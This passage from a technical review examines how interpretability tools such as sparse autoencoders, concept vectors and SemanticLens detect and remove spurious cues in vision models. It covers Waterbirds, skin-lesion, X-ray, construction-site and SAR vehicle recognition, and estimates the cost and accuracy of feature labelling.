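| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Transcoder circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The gain from 0.48 to 0.71 is the largest in the table, and the random control shows that ablating random active features doesn't produce it. But Waterbirds has four groups, and Chen and colleagues follow the SpLiCE paper in reporting only the two with land in the background. An edit that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often would also raise accuracy on waterbirds on land and slightly lower it on landbirds on land. Accuracy would fall most on landbirds on water, which the table leaves out. Without results for the other two groups, readers can't tell whether 0.71 is the edited classifier's worst-group accuracy.

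The procedure also needs background labels to sort the training pictures in the first two steps, so it removes a cue that was already known. The assumption in the last step is doubtful. Most training pictures with water show waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit, and the edit would remove it along with the water features. That could be one reason accuracy on landbirds on land fell by three points.

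### How good are dictionaries for vision models?

The two SAEs' weak results on Waterbirds raise the question of how well dictionaries describe vision models in general. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabeled images. They counted the features that responded to nearly all the ImageNet classes in some broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to nothing outside it. They found 479 among 491,520 dictionary features, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none among the model's 61,440 original units.

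The dictionaries clearly contain structure that the units lack, though only about 0.1% of their features pass this test. That figure isn't an estimate of how many features are meaningful, because graffiti and bird feeders, for example, don't correspond to any group of ImageNet classes, so even a perfect feature for either would fail.

Olson and colleagues also compared linear classifiers trained on the dictionary features with classifiers trained on the original activations. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on photographs selected because they fool classifiers, and on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the classes.

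| Model | Ordinary pictures | Photographs that fool classifiers | Artistic versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 with SAE | 83.8 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with SAE | 81.9 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet with SAE | 78.3 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues say in their summary that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar pictures, but their table supports this only in part. Accuracy on artistic versions fell for all three models, by nearly nine points for DINOv2. A classifier that uses only SAE features can therefore lose accuracy on unfamiliar pictures before anyone ablates a feature. Olson and colleagues didn't try to remove spurious cues, so their results don't show whether such a loss would outweigh the benefit of removing them.

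### Retraining on labelled groups

A developer who has background labels can also use them to retrain the classifier without inspecting any features. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, fits a new last layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It uses a small set of pictures with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background, so the background doesn't predict the kind of bird in that set.

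Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest, instead of the average loss over all pictures. Suppose a training set has 95 waterbirds on water with an average loss of 0.1 and 5 waterbirds on land with an average loss of 2.0. The overall average is only 0.195, but group DRO would train the classifier to reduce the 2.0.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of about 93% for last-layer retraining, about 91% for group DRO and about 75% for ordinary training. These figures come from a ResNet-50, whereas Chen and colleagues edited a classifier built on a CLIP transformer, whose accuracy on waterbirds on land was 48% before the edit, so the results aren't directly comparable. They provide no evidence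 that ablating features beats retraining when the developer has group labels, and the transcoder edit needs background labels too.

Group DRO normally needs a group label for every training picture, while last-layer retraining needs labels only for the balanced set. The smallest group limits the size of that set. If there are five pictures of waterbirds on land, a set balanced over four groups has only 20 pictures. Neither method can work when two of the groups are empty, as in the training set for SHIFT.

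Delzer and Bender compared several methods under conditions closer to this, with few pictures and a very strong correlation between cue and class. The correlation also held in the validation data, which developers use to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. Earlier evaluations often had plenty of validation pictures from the small groups. Methods based on explanations, including P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, generally did better than last-layer retraining and group DRO, but having so few validation pictures from the small groups made choosing settings unreliable.

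Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison. It generates altered versions of the training pictures that break the link between the spurious cue and the class, and trains the network on them. Bender had helped to develop this method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Group DRO may have been at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender applied it to a network that had already learned the cue, whereas developers typically use it from the start of training.

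They also tried to obtain the group labels automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters pictures with similar heatmaps. Pictures classified by their cue should form a separate cluster from pictures classified by the object. The method struggled with complex cues and very small groups, where developers most need help. Several of the explanation-based methods need the same labels. For example, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can't compute a CAV without knowing which pictures contain the cue.

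Inspecting features has a clearer advantage when there are many classes and cues. People using SpuFix had to judge only components, not individual pictures. To retrain the last layer not to rely on the same 322 cues, someone would have to find and label pictures with and without each cue. Sorting pictures by a component's activation would speed this up, but Neuhaus and colleagues expected it to still take considerable manual work.

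### Side effects of removal

The loss of accuracy is easiest to notice when it affects the whole test set, as with P-ClArC, but it can also fall mainly on one group. In Khani and Liang's example from the first section, removing the spurious feature has no effect when z_2 is 0, and the harm grows with the size of z_2. A developer who checks only the average error would miss this pattern.

Their example concerns a model retrained without the feature, whereas projection can have uneven effects because the removed direction also contains other information. In the skin lesion network, pictures of pale skin and white patches lay further along the reflection CAV than other clean pictures, so the projection changes them more. Bareeva and colleagues did not report accuracy by skin tone, but their finding is a good reason for developers of such a network to measure it.

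Removing one cue can also make a network depend more on another. Bareeva and colleagues cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that retraining can worsen reliance on shortcuts that nobody has labelled. A plausible explanation is that training gives more weight to whatever still predicts the class. If a developer balances the hummingbird pictures for feeders but many of them also show red flowers, the new last layer may rely more on flowers.

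Ablation without retraining can't increase the weight of the flower feature, but flowers may decide more predictions once the feeder no longer contributes. Further training after an ablation can increase that weight. Such training worked well in SHIFT, where gender was the only planted cue and its features stayed switched off, but if the researchers had overlooked a second cue, the training could have increased its weight. A developer should therefore measure reliance on every known cue before and after an edit, including those the edit didn't target.

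Removing spurious features is not enough when the model has learned no features of the object itself. One ImageNet model had learned to recognise ice hockey instead of pucks. Subtracting the contributions of the ice rink and the players from its "puck" score would stop some false alarms, but the model would still be unable to recognise a puck. For such a class, the developer needs new training pictures in which the object is clearly visible.

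## Case reports from medical, driving and military perception models

Researchers have also used feature-level tools on models built for practical tasks, such as recognising skin cancer, detecting objects in street scenes and warning of danger on building sites. A case report can show that an audit found a fault, but not how many it missed, because nobody has a full list of the model's faults. Researchers are probably less likely to publish an audit that found nothing.

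In the cases below, researchers worked on public models or ones they had trained themselves, rather than on deployed systems. They had the weights and often the training images. An outside auditor of a commercial or military system might not have access to either.

### SemanticLens and the melanoma audit

Besides searching a network's units by text, an auditor can use SemanticLens to compare them with a list of expected concepts. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, built it on image-text models such as CLIP. These place pictures and phrases in a shared space, where a picture of a ruler lies close to the word "ruler". The audit has five steps:

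1. For each unit, collect the pictures that activate it most strongly and crop them to the relevant part. On ImageNet, 30 pictures per unit gave a stable result.
2. Run the cropped pictures through the image-text model and average their positions. This gives the unit a position u_k in the shared space.
3. Write one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts, and find the position t_c of each phrase in the same space.
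4. Compute how well the unit matches each phrase.
5. Measure how much the unit contributes to predictions of the class.

The match in step 4 is a difference between two cosine similarities:

match(k, c) = cos(u_k, t_c) − cos(u_k, t_0)

Here t_0 is the position of an empty phrase, and subtracting it removes the similarity that the unit would have to any text. Suppose a unit has a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler", 0.21 to "ragged border" and 0.20 to the empty phrase. Its match is then 0.11 for "ruler", the spurious concept, and 0.01 for "ragged border", the valid one. If the unit also contributes strongly to "melanoma", the auditor has good reason to suspect that the network relies on rulers.

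Units that match neither list also need inspection, which can catch some cues that nobody thought to include. Dreyer and colleagues inspected unmatched units that mattered to the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and found that these units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. A polysemantic unit could still escape this check if its examples matched a valid concept well enough.

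Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures of people, palm trees and carts with no oxen in them. The network's "ox" score separated pictures showing only one of these cues from real pictures of oxen with an AUC above 0.98. With all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. An auditor who tests cues only one at a time can therefore underestimate their combined effect.

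The medical audit examined a VGG-16 research model that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions in ISIC2019. Its image-text model was a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. Most of the valid concepts came from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The spurious concepts, all reported in earlier papers, were hair, plasters, reddish skin, rulers, dark corners and skin markings.

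The search found units for blue plasters, red skin and measuring scales. The plaster and red-skin units contributed strongly to the "other" class, so a plaster next to a melanoma could make the network more likely to miss the melanoma. The scale units contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

Dreyer and colleagues compared two fixes. One removed 40 of the 512 units in the penultimate layer without retraining. The other retrained the network after removing pictures that contained the artefacts and pasting hand-made artefacts onto random training pictures. Both fixes slightly raised accuracy on clean test pictures, mainly for melanoma (from 71.4% to 72.8%).

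They also pasted real plasters and rulers onto clean test pictures, or added a red tint. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to these changes. With the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on pictures without melanoma still fell by more than 20%. This drop is surprising because the red-skin unit had counted towards the "other" class, so more red should have made that class more likely. The tint may have acted through the remaining units, or the network may not have responded to it as it does to naturally red skin.

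The audit therefore found cues that the model used, but much of the problem remained after the units that matched them were removed. Retraining had some advantage in the test because the retrained network had already been trained on pasted artefacts. The test and training pictures also came from the same collection, so the comparison doesn't show how well either fix would work in another clinic.

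### Concept vectors for skin lesions and X-rays

*Reveal to Revise* describes an audit that found a spurious cue in hand X-rays. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to record which side it is. The images in the dataset are scaled so that all hands are a similar size, which makes the letter look larger beside a younger child's hand. A network that estimates bone age can use the size of the letter instead of the bones.

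The researchers found this cue by looking at the pictures and regions most relevant to individual learned concepts. Clustering the explanations of whole predictions did not reveal it, although the same method found plasters in photographs of skin lesions. A test that only checks whether the letter is present could also miss the cue, because the model responds to the letter's relative size.

To correct the networks, the researchers fitted a CAV for each artefact and used it to mark where the artefact was in a picture. They then compared the ClArC methods from the previous section with Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which during training penalises predictions that are sensitive to pixels inside the marked area. They retrained the networks' last layers for ten epochs with each method.

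The table gives percentage accuracy on skin lesion pictures after the researchers pasted in either plasters or a planted text that had appeared with one class during training.

| Network and pasted cue | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, plaster | 71.5 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-18, plaster | 76.8 | 75.9 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0, plaster | 80.1 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
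| VGG-16, planted text | 19.1 | 19.1 | 21.0 | 32.4 |
| ResNet-18, planted text | 35.6 | 34.4 | 45.3 | 75.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, planted text | 30.2 | 29.8 | 79.4 | 65.9 |

Without the planted text, the uncorrected networks reached 87% to 91% accuracy, so the text was a very strong cue. P-ClArC, which projects out the CAV, hardly changed accuracy on pictures with the text. RRR raised it by 13 to 40 points. For plasters, no method raised accuracy by more than three points. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because a pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion.

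The corrections looked more effective in heatmaps than in accuracy tests. When the researchers used RRR to correct a VGG-16 for skin markers, plasters and rulers in turn, the share of the heatmap on plasters fell from 45.5% to 15.7%, but accuracy on images with pasted plasters rose only from 71.5% to 74.5%. Correcting for skin markers alone had already reduced the share on plasters to 35.0%, so there was no sign that the network had shifted its reliance to another known cue.

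Pahde and colleagues later applied a similar process to skin lesions, pictures of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some of the cues occurred naturally in the data, such as pacemakers, which are more common in X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. The researchers added four others themselves: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness, and static in one ECG lead.

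Different methods revealed different cues in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma. Clustering the input heatmaps revealed the black circle, which is always in the same place, but not the rulers, which can lie anywhere in the image. Clustering by the relevance of the network's internal units revealed both. A map that grouped units with similar roles also revealed rulers, along with a bluish tint.

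The extra brightness in chest X-rays was hard to see on the map of units but easy to find by clustering predictions. Very common cues, such as the timestamp, sometimes did not stand out because the methods flag unusual behaviour. Pahde and colleagues report that their methods together detected every cue they considered. The researchers had planted four of these cues and knew of others from earlier work, so the result doesn't show how often the methods would find unknown cues.

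They also sorted pictures by their activation along a CAV to find more examples of a known cue. This generally separated pictures with the cue from the rest better than the best single unit did. Some of the highest-scoring pictures labeled clean actually contained rulers or pacemakers. CAVs for pacemakers worked near the output but failed in earlier layers.

An auditor can therefore start with a few examples, inspect the highest-scoring unlabelled images, correct the labels and fit a better CAV. This makes CAVs useful for collecting evidence even when projecting them out doesn't fix the model.

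### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, but it can use evidence from outside the box. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) extends Achtibat and colleagues' heatmaps, one for each learned concept, to detectors and to segmentation models, which label every pixel. The method then uses the object's known box or outline to calculate how much each concept encodes the object or its background.

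The researchers applied the method to the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 and to two segmentation models, using public datasets including Cityscapes street scenes. They found concepts that depended on context, such as a "vertical bar" concept that responded to a hurdle.

An auditor can use the context score to choose which concepts to test, but the score doesn't establish that a concept is harmful. The important test for a driving model would be whether it still detects a car or pedestrian without the usual surroundings.

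*BlueGlass* examines Grounding DINO, a public detector that finds objects from text descriptions. The researchers trained an SAE on one of the detector's later layers and looked at the 64 strongest examples for each dictionary feature. They infer from these examples that the detector might sometimes use hands as a shortcut. An ablation on pictures with hands but no target object would provide better evidence.

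### False alarms on building sites

Construction researchers have begun using vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to look for hazards, but these models often raise false alarms. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, investigated whether this happens because the models fail to recognise what is in the picture or because they rely too much on a learned association between workers, excavators and danger.

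Zhou tested two public models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 355 pairs of edited site photographs. Each pair showed the same worker close to an excavator in one photograph and far from it in the other. A third version of each scene had no worker. The prompt asked whether the visible worker was close enough for the excavator to strike, and the models had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

| Scene | Qwen answers "HAZARD" | InternVL answers "HAZARD" |
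|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11.0% | 100% |
| Worker far from excavator | 76.1% | 100% |
| Worker close to excavator | 84.8% | 100% |

For Qwen, adding a worker far from the excavator raised the hazard score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker close to it. For InternVL, the ratio was 3.2. Workers and excavators are both part of this kind of accident, so neither is spurious in the usual sense. The problem is that the two together can trigger a warning even when the worker is out of reach.

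Qwen did encode the worker's position. A linear probe on one of its later layers separated near from far pictures with an AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.681 for the model's own answers. Zhou concludes that the main problem is how the model makes its decision, rather than how it recognises the objects or their positions.

Zhou also trained SAEs at five points in the model, using activations from 44,907 pictures. The best dictionary feature for workers had an AUC of 0.857 on held-out pictures, and the best one for excavators had 0.826. For near versus far, the best feature in the same layer as the probe had 0.548, little better than guessing. An auditor who read only the dictionary could easily have concluded that the model didn't encode distance. A sparse dictionary can therefore miss information that a simple probe recovers, at least when the information is spread over many features.

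Zhou then looked for parts of the models that caused the false alarms. Removing single neurons or small groups of attention heads, which pass information between tokens, did not selectively stop the false alarms. An early search found heads whose removal reduced false alarms in Qwen, but removing them also made the model miss more real hazards. Raising the threshold for a warning would have produced the same trade-off.

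Zhou's most successful correction lowered the hazard score by shifting the model's activations when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. This resembles Bareeva and colleagues' conditional corrections for skin lesions. The share of far pictures that Qwen correctly called safe rose from 21.7% to 57.5%, while the share of near pictures that it correctly flagged fell from 85.6% to 77.5%. With only a threshold change, Qwen would have correctly called 35.5% of the far pictures safe while flagging the same share of near pictures. The correction didn't change any of InternVL's answers.

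These results came from held-out pairs, but those pairs were edited in the same way as the ones used to fit the probe. On 140 unedited site photographs, the probe's AUC for separating real violations from safe scenes was only 0.521. The uncorrected Qwen model flagged 65 of the 70 violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes. The case therefore reveals a serious fault, but the correction depends on a probe that failed on unedited photographs.

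### Background clutter in military radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in bad weather. MSTAR, a public dataset that US military research agencies released in the late 1990s, has long been the main test for recognising vehicles in these pictures. It contains ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks identify about 99% of its standard test pictures correctly.

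Much of that score may come from clutter, the echoes from the ground around the vehicle. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), all the pictures of one type of vehicle often have the same background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the scenes are all flat grassland, but that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation can change the echoes. A person looking at the pictures might not notice these differences.

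Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2004. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reviews several earlier tests. In one, a network trained only on clutter identified over 40% of the vehicles. In another, masking the clutter reduced a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, while masking the vehicle reduced it to 27%. Heatmaps of a different network indicated that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

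Shaya repeated the masking test with ConvNeXt-Small, a more recent network, and extended it to ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Whole picture | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10.0 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
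| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

Shaya trained and tested with the same kind of masking, so each column comes from different networks. The 73.3% shows how much information the background contains, not how much of it a network trained on whole pictures uses. The new scenes give better evidence of use. Networks trained on the vehicle alone scored eight points higher on them than networks trained on whole pictures, which suggests that the whole-picture networks had learned misleading cues from the background. But both did badly, so removing the background solves only a small part of the problem.

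Training on more radar data didn't remove the background cue. SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, did about as well as ConvNeXt on whole images from MSTAR and the familiar ATRNet-STAR scenes. With the vehicle removed, it was four to six percentage points more accurate than ConvNeXt. Shaya suggests that pre-training may have taught SARATR-X to represent terrain well, but did not test this.

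Li and colleagues measured how much the clutter contributes when the network has the whole picture. They divided each picture into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, then calculated a Shapley value for each region. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the class score when that region is added, over all possible orders of adding the regions.

Suppose there are two regions, clutter and the vehicle, and the score is 0 with neither, 4 with clutter alone, 6 with the vehicle alone and 12 with both. Clutter adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 5. The vehicle adds 6 or 8, so its value is 7. Clutter therefore accounts for 5/12 of the score, or about 42%.

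Clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total across eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest share and the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%, so a developer choosing by test accuracy would have picked the model most dependent on clutter.

Part of the cue is the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness, which follows a similar pattern across classes in the training and test sets. When Li and colleagues randomised this ratio, the clutter contributed less. The larger networks still relied on the clutter's texture, so correcting only the brightness would leave some of the cue in place.

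Other researchers have tried retraining. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* trains a network to give a vehicle similar features in different clutter. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) adds a training penalty to reduce the background's influence and reports better results on MSTAR. It also reports that networks trained on the vehicle alone do significantly better than networks trained on whole pictures. Shaya found this advantage only on new scenes in ATRNet-STAR, not on MSTAR's standard test. MSTAR alone is a weak test of these fixes because its test pictures share the clutter patterns of its training pictures.

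The evidence that models use clutter as a cue comes from masking, heatmaps and Shapley values for regions, not from inspecting learned features. Those methods were enough to find the problem because the researchers could separate the vehicle from its surroundings. But the methods don't show which learned features represent the clutter, or whether switching those features off would help.

The closest feature-level work concerns ordinary photographs. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a network that recognises aircraft types and examined the image patches that most strongly activated each feature. It concludes that some features are partly interpretable, a much weaker result than showing that an auditor could find and remove a spurious cue.

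SemanticLens would also be harder to use on radar images, because it needs an image-text model that represents them well. In early tests, Shaya found that features from CLIP and from SARCLIP, a version for radar, did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task. A text search might still work, but its labels would need careful checking.

A search of research preprints found no feature-level audit of a deployed military perception model. The search did not cover news reports or official documents, and armed forces may keep such audits secret. The public evidence on military target recognition therefore comes from research models and public datasets, although the clutter problem has been known for more than twenty years.

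## What an audit of a fielded perception model would require

A fielded perception model is one in use, such as a car's camera software or a drone's target recogniser. Most of the methods described so far come from research on classifiers that give one label to one photograph. A fielded model typically detects and tracks objects in video, may combine several sensors, often runs in compressed form, and changes whenever its developer retrains it. An outside auditor may not have access to its weights or data.

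### Fitting the tools to the model

A detector scores every box it draws. SpuFix and neural PCA need a class score that is a simple sum over the penultimate layer, so they would work on a detector only if its box scores have that form. The auditor would also have to apply them box by box.

Methods that need only a score carry over more easily. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent on a language model that searches for cues without looking inside the network:

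1. Propose a cue, for example by looking at pictures that score highly.
2. Generate or edit pictures to add or remove the cue, and compare the network's scores.
3. After settling on a cue, generate new pictures that should score high and others that should score low.
4. If the two sets of scores don't separate clearly, revise the proposal and start again, for at most ten rounds.

Tests with the agent showed that the pedestrian scores of YOLOv8, a detector trained for driving, depended on crosswalks and that the detector gave higher scores to cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle. These results come from generated pictures, so they don't show how many real pedestrians the detector would miss away from a crosswalk, but a tester can use them to decide what to film.

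Video and fused sensors are harder to audit. A tracker carries information from one frame to the next, so its cue may be a movement, which still pictures can't show. In a model that combines a camera with an infrared sensor, a unit may respond only to a particular combination of inputs. The auditor would have to look at clips, or at both sensors' data side by side, and could test a suspected cue by changing one sensor's input and keeping the other fixed. Automatic labelling would also need an image-text model that covers the sensor. Dreyer and colleagues had one for skin lesions, but the radar version that Shaya tried performed poorly. None of the case reports in the previous section covers tracking or fused sensors, so it isn't clear how well these adaptations would work.

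To fit a model onto small hardware, developers often round its weights to fewer digits or delete some of its units. Rounding leaves the units in place, so their labels probably still hold, but a dictionary or concept activation vector fitted to the original model's activations may match the rounded model's less well. Deleting units can shift a cue's influence onto the remaining units. An auditor who inspects the original model should therefore repeat the ablations and the tests on cue-only pictures with the compressed version. If the hardware exposes only outputs, the auditor can repeat the picture tests but not the ablations.

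Retraining can make an earlier inspection out of date. To compare two versions of a model, Dreyer and colleagues place every unit in the shared space of pictures and text and compute

similarity(new → old) = average over the new model's units of the highest cosine similarity to any old unit

The auditor should look at each new unit's best match as well as the average. If three new units have best matches of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the average is 0.75, but the unit at 0.40 is the one that needs inspecting. In one comparison of two ResNet-50s, the less thoroughly trained network used a mop-like unit for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat, while the other network had a separate unit for the dog. Dreyer and colleagues also warn that two units with similar meanings may have different functions. A unit can keep its meaning while its weight for a class grows, so the auditor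 has to recheck the weights.

The auditor's access determines which methods are available. With outputs alone, the auditor can use Li and colleagues' agent, photographs of suspected cues, and the recompression and blurring tests described earlier. Li and colleagues say the agent's dependence on an image generator limits it on rare or unfamiliar subjects, which probably include military vehicles on radar. With the weights but not the training data, the auditor can inspect units using other pictures, though these may lack the cues peculiar to the training set. Neuhaus and colleagues' visualisations, which start from a grey image, require a robust model, and the auditor would struggle to produce a comparable one without the training data.

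### The hours of reading

Neuhaus and colleagues' labeller took about 45 seconds to judge ten components for a class, or 4.5 seconds each. Chen and colleagues used dictionaries with 6,144 features per layer for vision transformers with 12 layers:

6,144 × 12 = 73,728 features
73,728 × 4.5 seconds ≈ 92 hours

One person could therefore read the whole dictionary once in a little over two working weeks if the features were as easy to judge as those components. This estimate is optimistic because the labeller saw only components already selected as likely to trigger a class, whereas many dictionary features in early layers respond to colours and lines. An auditor can't tell whether a feature for "blue" is spurious without knowing which later features use it.

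Other studies suggest a slower pace. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B, a language model. The experts averaged 28 to 65 seconds per judgement, depending on the person and the task. Reading passages of text probably takes longer than looking at pictures, but Singla and Feizi's paid workers also needed about 45 seconds for each feature of an image network.

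| Pace | Seconds per feature | Hours for 73,728 features |
|---|---|---|
| Neuhaus and colleagues' labeller | 4.5 | 92 |
| *DECODE*, fastest average | 28 | 573 |
| Singla and Feizi's workers | 45 | 922 |
| *DECODE*, slowest average | 65 | 1,331 |

These figures are for one reader. A second reader who judged every feature would double them, while one who checked only the features the first had marked would add much less time but wouldn't catch any that the first had missed.

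The estimate also covers only one class. If a recogniser had 40 vehicle types and the auditor judged every feature for each type, the audit would take nearly 3,700 hours even at the fastest pace. A more sensible plan would be to name each feature once and then judge only the most influential ones for each class. Judging ten features for each of 40 classes would add half an hour at the fastest pace.

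Chen and colleagues tried dictionaries of 1,536 to 12,288 features per layer. At 4.5 seconds per feature, going through every layer would take 23 to 184 hours. The larger dictionaries had less interpretable features but reproduced the network's computation better, so an auditor who chooses a small dictionary to save time leaves more of the network unexamined.

After retraining, the auditor needs a new dictionary. Matching its features to the old ones would shorten the second reading, but only from 92 hours to about 65 if the two dictionaries shared about 30% of their features, as in the finding on language models that Chanin cites.

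At the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their experts, a single pass would cost between about $6,500 and $93,000, which an aviation or defence programme could afford. A bigger concern is whether the reading would produce correct judgements.

### How accurate automatic labels are

A language model or image-text model can label features without a human reader. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how well five automatic methods label units in two ImageNet networks. For 100 units per network, they had online workers mark which pictures contained what the label named, then computed the correlation between those marks and the unit's activation. A label that predicted the activation perfectly would score 1.

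The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged 0.19, and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.16. Two methods that use large language models to write labels averaged 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods use only the pictures that activate a unit most, so their labels are too specific to describe its weaker responses.

A correlation of 0.19 isn't an error rate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that many units have no single correct description, because they respond to several things or to patterns that are hard to put into words. Labels for dictionary features might do better, since each feature is meant to respond to one thing.

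Checking labels with people is also difficult. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare cues. If 10 of 10,000 pictures contain a feeder, workers with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them but would also mark about 1,300 pictures without one. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing which pictures to show and combining two workers' answers with a model's estimate. This brought the cost down to $0.72 per label, or about $53,000 for 73,728 labels.

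*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) gives a more favourable figure, confirming automatic labels for 32 of 64 units in a scene classifier. A label counted as confirmed if its unit was active for at least 80% of new pictures of the named concept. But the unit labelled "snowy mountain" was active for 53% of other pictures as well as 95% of snowy mountains. An auditor who relied on that label would overlook most of what activates the unit.

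When searching for spurious features, the worst mistake is to label a cue as the object it accompanies. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) describes a unit that responds to cartons but might get the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. If the unit contributed to the class "cat", an auditor relying on that label would accept it as a core feature.

Their remedy is to pair each picture that strongly activates the unit with a similar picture that doesn't, such as a cat without a carton. They place both in the space of an image-text model and subtract what the two share:

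v = p − γ (p · n) n

Here p is the position of the activating picture, n is the position of its partner, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. Suppose the space has one axis for cartons and one for cats, the cat in a carton lies at (0.6, 0.8), and the cat alone lies at (0, 1). Without the subtraction, "cat" is the better label, but with γ = 1 the result is (0.6, 0), and "carton" is better. Bouanani and colleagues report that such pairs made labels more faithful, including for a network that classifies skin lesions. The method needs pictures of the object without the cue. If every hand X-ray in the auditor's collection has the same hospital tag, none can serve as the partner.

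The evidence for automatic checking on language models is mixed. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated 40 interpretations without seeing the automatic scores. One agreed with the automatic pass-or-fail decision in 38 cases and the other in 37. In *C2R* (2026), a language model's predictions of when a feature would be active matched people's predictions 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74.

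Kim and colleagues found more serious errors in automatic scoring. They sorted 16,384 features into five categories, including well-explained features and "noisy" features, whose examples have no coherent pattern. They then compared the results with a reference set of 233 features. A procedure that used only automatic scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. Its macro-F1, which weights every category equally and equals 1 for perfect sorting, was 0.36.

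Individually, the three experts scored little better, at 0.37 to 0.41, because each had labelled only about a hundred features by hand and a classifier had extended those judgements to the rest. Their manual labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The three experts' work scored 0.62 when Kim and colleagues pooled it. One of the researchers had built the reference set with help from a language model. The set contains many features chosen because they were hard to classify, so these scores are probably lower than they would be for typical features.

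The explanations in *DECODE* came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may write better labels, but they can't find a pattern in a feature that has none. For each expert, the final sorting classed 43% to 46% of all features as noisy. If a vision dictionary were similar, nearly half of the 92 hours would go on features no reader could judge.

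Automatic audits can also flag more concepts than people have time to investigate. Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 further ImageNet classes with SemanticLens and found that the network used spurious or background concepts for every one, such as snow for "shovel". An auditor would still have to find out which of these concepts could cause a wrong prediction.

### Estimating what an audit has missed

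No existing method puts an upper limit on how many spurious features an audit has missed, partly because there is no complete list to compare the findings with. The features recovered from the network may also be incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that no general theorem shows that these features are the unique and complete set. It is also unknown whether a sparse autoencoder would recover the same dictionary each time, apart from order and scale. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders only indirectly reflect a transformer's attention, the part that moves information between patches. A cue that depends on attention might therefore not appear as a feature.

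The auditor can also miss a cue, even after reading every feature, if none of the pictures used for inspection contains it.

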